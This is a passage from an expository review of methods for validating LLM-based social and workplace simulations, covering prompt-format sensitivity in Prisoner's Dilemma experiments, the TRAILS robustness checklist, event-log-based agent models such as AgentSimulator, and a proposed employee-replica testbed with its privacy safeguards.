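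Even a clear failure may not show what went wrong. Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers never test a hypothesis in isolation. If simulated employees hand over work too slowly, the fault could lie in the LLM, the prompt, the memory system or the environment.

### How far a prompt can move a result

A simulation's results should also hold under changes unrelated to the system it represents. Ye and colleagues tested this in a position paper that includes two experiments, each with 30 runs per condition.

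The first was the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who both cooperate get 3 points each per round, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. All agents received the same description, formatted as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, which told them to be strategic and maximise their payoff.

Against a programmed opponent that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. The payoffs allow no larger gap, so agents with the table must have defected in practically every round and agents with the paragraph in practically none. Agents with the bulleted list earned 1.46 points less than those with the table, which means they defected in about 27% of rounds. The 76-point gap mentioned earlier comes from games between agents that could react to each other,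 where pairs with the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs with the paragraph. That is almost three times the difference of about 27 percentage points against the fixed opponent.

The size of the effect depended on the model. The gap in cooperation between the formats was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who had tried only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format doesn't matter. With GPT-5.2, describing the game in moral terms also raised cooperation, while changing how the agents saw the game's history mostly moved it by less than 10 points.

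In the second experiment, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation spent 15 rounds posting and replying on a simulated social network. The researchers changed the structure of the network and several settings.

| Change | Share of interaction between agents on the same side |
|---|---|
| Starting network slightly more sorted by opinion | 46.2% to 54.2% |
| Feed showing 10 posts instead of 5 | 54.2% to 56.8% |
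| Best-connected agents opposed to regulation, or in favour | 69.0%, 75.9% |
| Longer or shorter memory | No significant change |
| Agents active more or less often | No significant change |

Some of these effects are legitimate findings. A network that starts more sorted should produce more contact between people who agree, and Ye and colleagues treat that as a condition on the result. The format of an agent's description has no counterpart in the real system, so a result that depends on it reflects the implementation. By the same reasoning, changing who may delegate to whom should change how a simulated company behaves, but reformatting the job descriptions should not.

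Ye and colleagues built a checklist called TRAILS around this distinction. It lists eight kinds of change to the simulation's design, such as the underlying model, the memory system and the rules for who interacts, and five to its presentation, such as wording and the order of instructions. The researcher states a claim, decides beforehand which changes should not affect it, and then reports the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive.

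The Prisoner's Dilemma is probably a harsh test because one defection can provoke another, so a small change can move a pair of agents from steady cooperation to steady defection. Tasks without this feedback may be more stable, and Ye and colleagues found several changes that made little difference. But many coordination tasks have feedback, including the beer game, where Long and colleagues saw small early differences between runs grow.

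Thorough audits are expensive. Testing three formats with four models, 30 times per combination, takes 360 runs. If each run covered one simulated year and every model cost the same, this would cost about $6,400 at TaskWeave's rate of $17.84 per simulated year with GPT-4o-mini. The same audit would be unaffordable for a simulation as expensive as Smallville. Ye and colleagues answer this objection by recommending that researchers check the choices most likely to affect the particular claim and state which ones remain unchecked.

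### Adequate for what?

Defenders of these simulations reply that no model matches reality in every respect and a model only has to be good enough for its purpose. Critics largely accept the principle. Larooij and Törnberg define validity similarly, and Zhao and colleagues do not consider a Level 1 simulation worse than a Level 3 one if its maker only wants to try out ideas.

Taillandier and colleagues distinguish four uses of LLMs in simulations. They see high value in training games and other interactive settings, where users need plausible characters, provided designers guard against invented facts. They accept exploration, the search for ideas worth testing, if the result is robust and could in principle be proved wrong. They would allow an LLM to help explain a mechanism only as a limited component of an explicit model, and only if it explains more than a simple rule does. They think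 current methods cannot support precise forecasts, such as forecasts of a policy's effect.

They also warn about what they call "physics washing". A simulation with accurate roads or carefully balanced accounts can look rigorous, and readers may then trust the agents' decisions although nobody has checked them.

A simulation can be useful for exploration even when it is wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe a year-long project in which researchers built LLM simulations with a university's emergency-preparedness team. The team doubted the simulations' predictions even when the agents were believable. But seeing something unrealistic reminded members of concerns they hadn't written down, such as wheelchair ramps during an evacuation. Once one scenario had matched what they knew of the university's graduation ceremony, they became more willing to consider the others.

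In that project, people with experience of real evacuations corrected the simulation as they went. Calling a simulation exploratory is harder to defend when it is an excuse made after the fact. Zhao and colleagues cite the philosopher Eckhart Arnold, who studied three decades of Prisoner's Dilemma simulations and found hardly any successful applications to real events. When critics pointed this out, modellers tended to call their work exploratory without explaining what it had established. Ye and colleagues note that researchers already use LLM simulations to evaluate public-health measures and changes to online platforms, uses that go well beyond exploration.

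When researchers use a simulation to find new ideas, those ideas are worth testing if enough of them turn out to be true. The published evidence doesn't yet measure this. Zhang and colleagues' nine experiments show how often LLM agents reproduce effects already studied in people, but not how often effects that appear among the agents also appear among people. To measure that, researchers would have to publish a batch of simulated predictions, run the human experiments for all of them, and count the successes and false alarms.

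### Testing against a firm's event log

Simulations of work have a source of data that most social simulations lack. When employees process a loan application or an order, the company's software often records each step in an event log. The log lists the case, the activity, its start and end times, and the person or system that carried it out, so it records how tasks were allocated.

*AgentSimulator* (Kirchdorfer, Blümel and colleagues, 2024) builds agent-based models directly from such logs. Its agents use no LLM, and all their behaviour comes from statistics the program collects from the logs.

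1. It creates one agent for each person or system in the log.
2. It works out when each agent is available and which activities it performs.
3. It fits a distribution of working times for each combination of agent and activity, so a junior clerk can take 45 minutes over a check that a senior one finishes in 15 to 20.
4. It counts which activity tends to follow each sequence of earlier ones.
5. It counts how often each agent passes work to each other agent. If Angela's cases always go next to Patrick and never to Maria, the probabilities are 1 and 0.

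The simulation then generates new cases and allocates the work in one of two ways. In the centralised version, the next activity depends on company-wide frequencies, and the first qualified agent who is free takes it. In the decentralised version, the next activity depends on the current agent's own habits, and that agent asks colleagues to take it in order of how often it has handed them work before.

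Kirchdorfer and colleagues used the first 80% of cases in each log to build the model and the last 20% to test it. They chose between the two versions by simulating the last part of that first 80%, so the test cases didn't affect the choice. They averaged ten runs per log and compared the simulated and real logs on the order of activities, their timing, and the cycle time (how long a case takes from start to finish). This comes close to what pattern-oriented modelling requires, since the model has to match several patterns at once in cases that weren't used to build it.

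Five of the nine logs were synthetic. For the four real ones, the table gives the distance between simulated and real cycle times, where lower is better. Simod starts from the sequence of activities instead of the people, DeepGenerator is a neural network, and DeepSimulator combines the two approaches.

| Log | Cases | Simod | DeepGenerator | DeepSimulator | AgentSimulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
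| Recognition of academic credentials | 954 | 93.5 | 95.1 | 48.2 | 76.5 |
| Manufacturing | 225 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 43.3 | 25.8 |
| Loan applications, 2012 | 8,616 | 155.5 | 176.8 | 173.5 | 90.1 |
| Loan applications, 2017 | 30,276 | 148.4 | 172.9 | 30.3 | 22.8 |

AgentSimulator came closest on three of the four, and on five of all nine. No method won on every log or every measure.

Centralised and decentralised allocation gave very different results. For the 2017 loan applications, the distance halved when agents could choose whom to hand work to. In manufacturing, centralised allocation reduced it from 45.7 to 25.8. The log can therefore indicate how a firm coordinates its work, which was a design choice in CareerAgent and TaskWeave.

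The same test would work for LLM agents. Researchers could give an LLM the history of a case and a list of colleagues, let it choose who should handle the case next, and score its choices on the held-out 20%. AgentSimulator would be the baseline. If the LLM did no better than a table of past frequencies, the firm would have little reason to pay for it. Recent private logs would be best, because the public logs have been available for years and may be in the LLM's training data.

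An event log is incomplete, however. It records that Angela passed a case to Patrick, but not the phone call in which he agreed to take it. AgentSimulator doesn't yet model fatigue, or people who work on several cases at once or in batches. The last 20% of a log usually comes from the same organisation under much the same rules, so a good score on it shows that the model can continue existing habits, but not that it can predict what happens after a reorganisation.

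That limit matters for a follow-up by Kirchdorfer, Doumeni and colleagues (2026), *From Global Policies to Local Strategies*. They searched for better habits by changing the probabilities of who hands work to whom. Their algorithm starts with the observed habits and random alternatives, simulates each, keeps the best, and combines and alters them over many rounds. It doesn't change any step with only one possible recipient, since that probably reflects a firm rule. On average, the policies it found cut costs by 37% and waiting time by 58%.

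The algorithm scores each policy with the simulator, so these savings depend on people following the new pattern and working just as quickly with unfamiliar partners. A firm could test this by introducing the recommended handovers in one department and comparing the new event log with the simulated one.

### A testbed built on employee data

Event logs can't show how employees feel about a change, which may determine whether they go along with it. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy*, propose simulating employees' reactions with LLM agents that each represent a real, consenting employee. In their main example, a company is choosing among three ways to introduce an AI tool. It can normally try only one at a time on the same staff, and may wait months for results. In the simulation, it could run all three and compare how each agent responds.

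Each agent would have two layers. A description of the employee's role and background would first lead the LLM toward answers typical of similar people. The employee's own questionnaire scores, on topics such as engagement at work and trust in the team, would then adjust those answers to the individual. During the simulation, the agent would receive events from the employee's real calendar, such as a morning of back-to-back meetings, or events that an LLM invents. To simulate the introduction of a new AI tool, particular agents would get access to it from a particular date.

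Vaid and Whillans propose to check four features of the agents' simulated states against real employees:

- their average levels
- how much they vary within one person from moment to moment
- how different states move together
- how gradually they change

The second is likely to be hard because LLM agents in the ordering experiments varied less than people did. Their averages could look right despite this.

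They also want the agents to reproduce the known effects of past changes, which is a much stricter test. Suppose a company gave its Leeds office a new tool in March and its York office the same tool in June. Between March and June, average trust in the team fell by 0.3 points in Leeds and rose by 0.1 in York. The tool's estimated effect is then −0.4, assuming the offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Agents that matched both offices' average trust in February could still predict no effect, or a positive one. With a dozen such changes, a company could see how often the simulation gets the direction and size right. Few companies have a dozen well-documented changes, so the evidence would probably have to come from many companies.

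Vaid and Whillans say they have developed and validated such a platform, but their article is a proposal and gives no accuracy figures. They recommend that regulators require testing on data the model has never seen and publication of the results, favourable or not, as with clinical trials. They present the testbed as a way to narrow the options before a real pilot, and the final decision would still depend on the pilot's results.

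The system would hold psychological profiles of named employees, so its data would be sensitive. Vaid and Whillans would ask for consent again whenever the purpose changes, log every query, open the system to outside audits, and design it so that results can't be used in performance reviews. They consider experiments on replicas of real employees closer to experiments on the employees themselves than to ordinary modelling.

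Consent also affects accuracy. Employees who agree to take part may trust management more or feel more secure in their jobs than those who decline, so a policy that suits their replicas could fail with everyone else. A company could use its own records to compare the two groups' roles and length of service, but not their trust in management, because it would have questionnaire scores only for those who agreed to answer.
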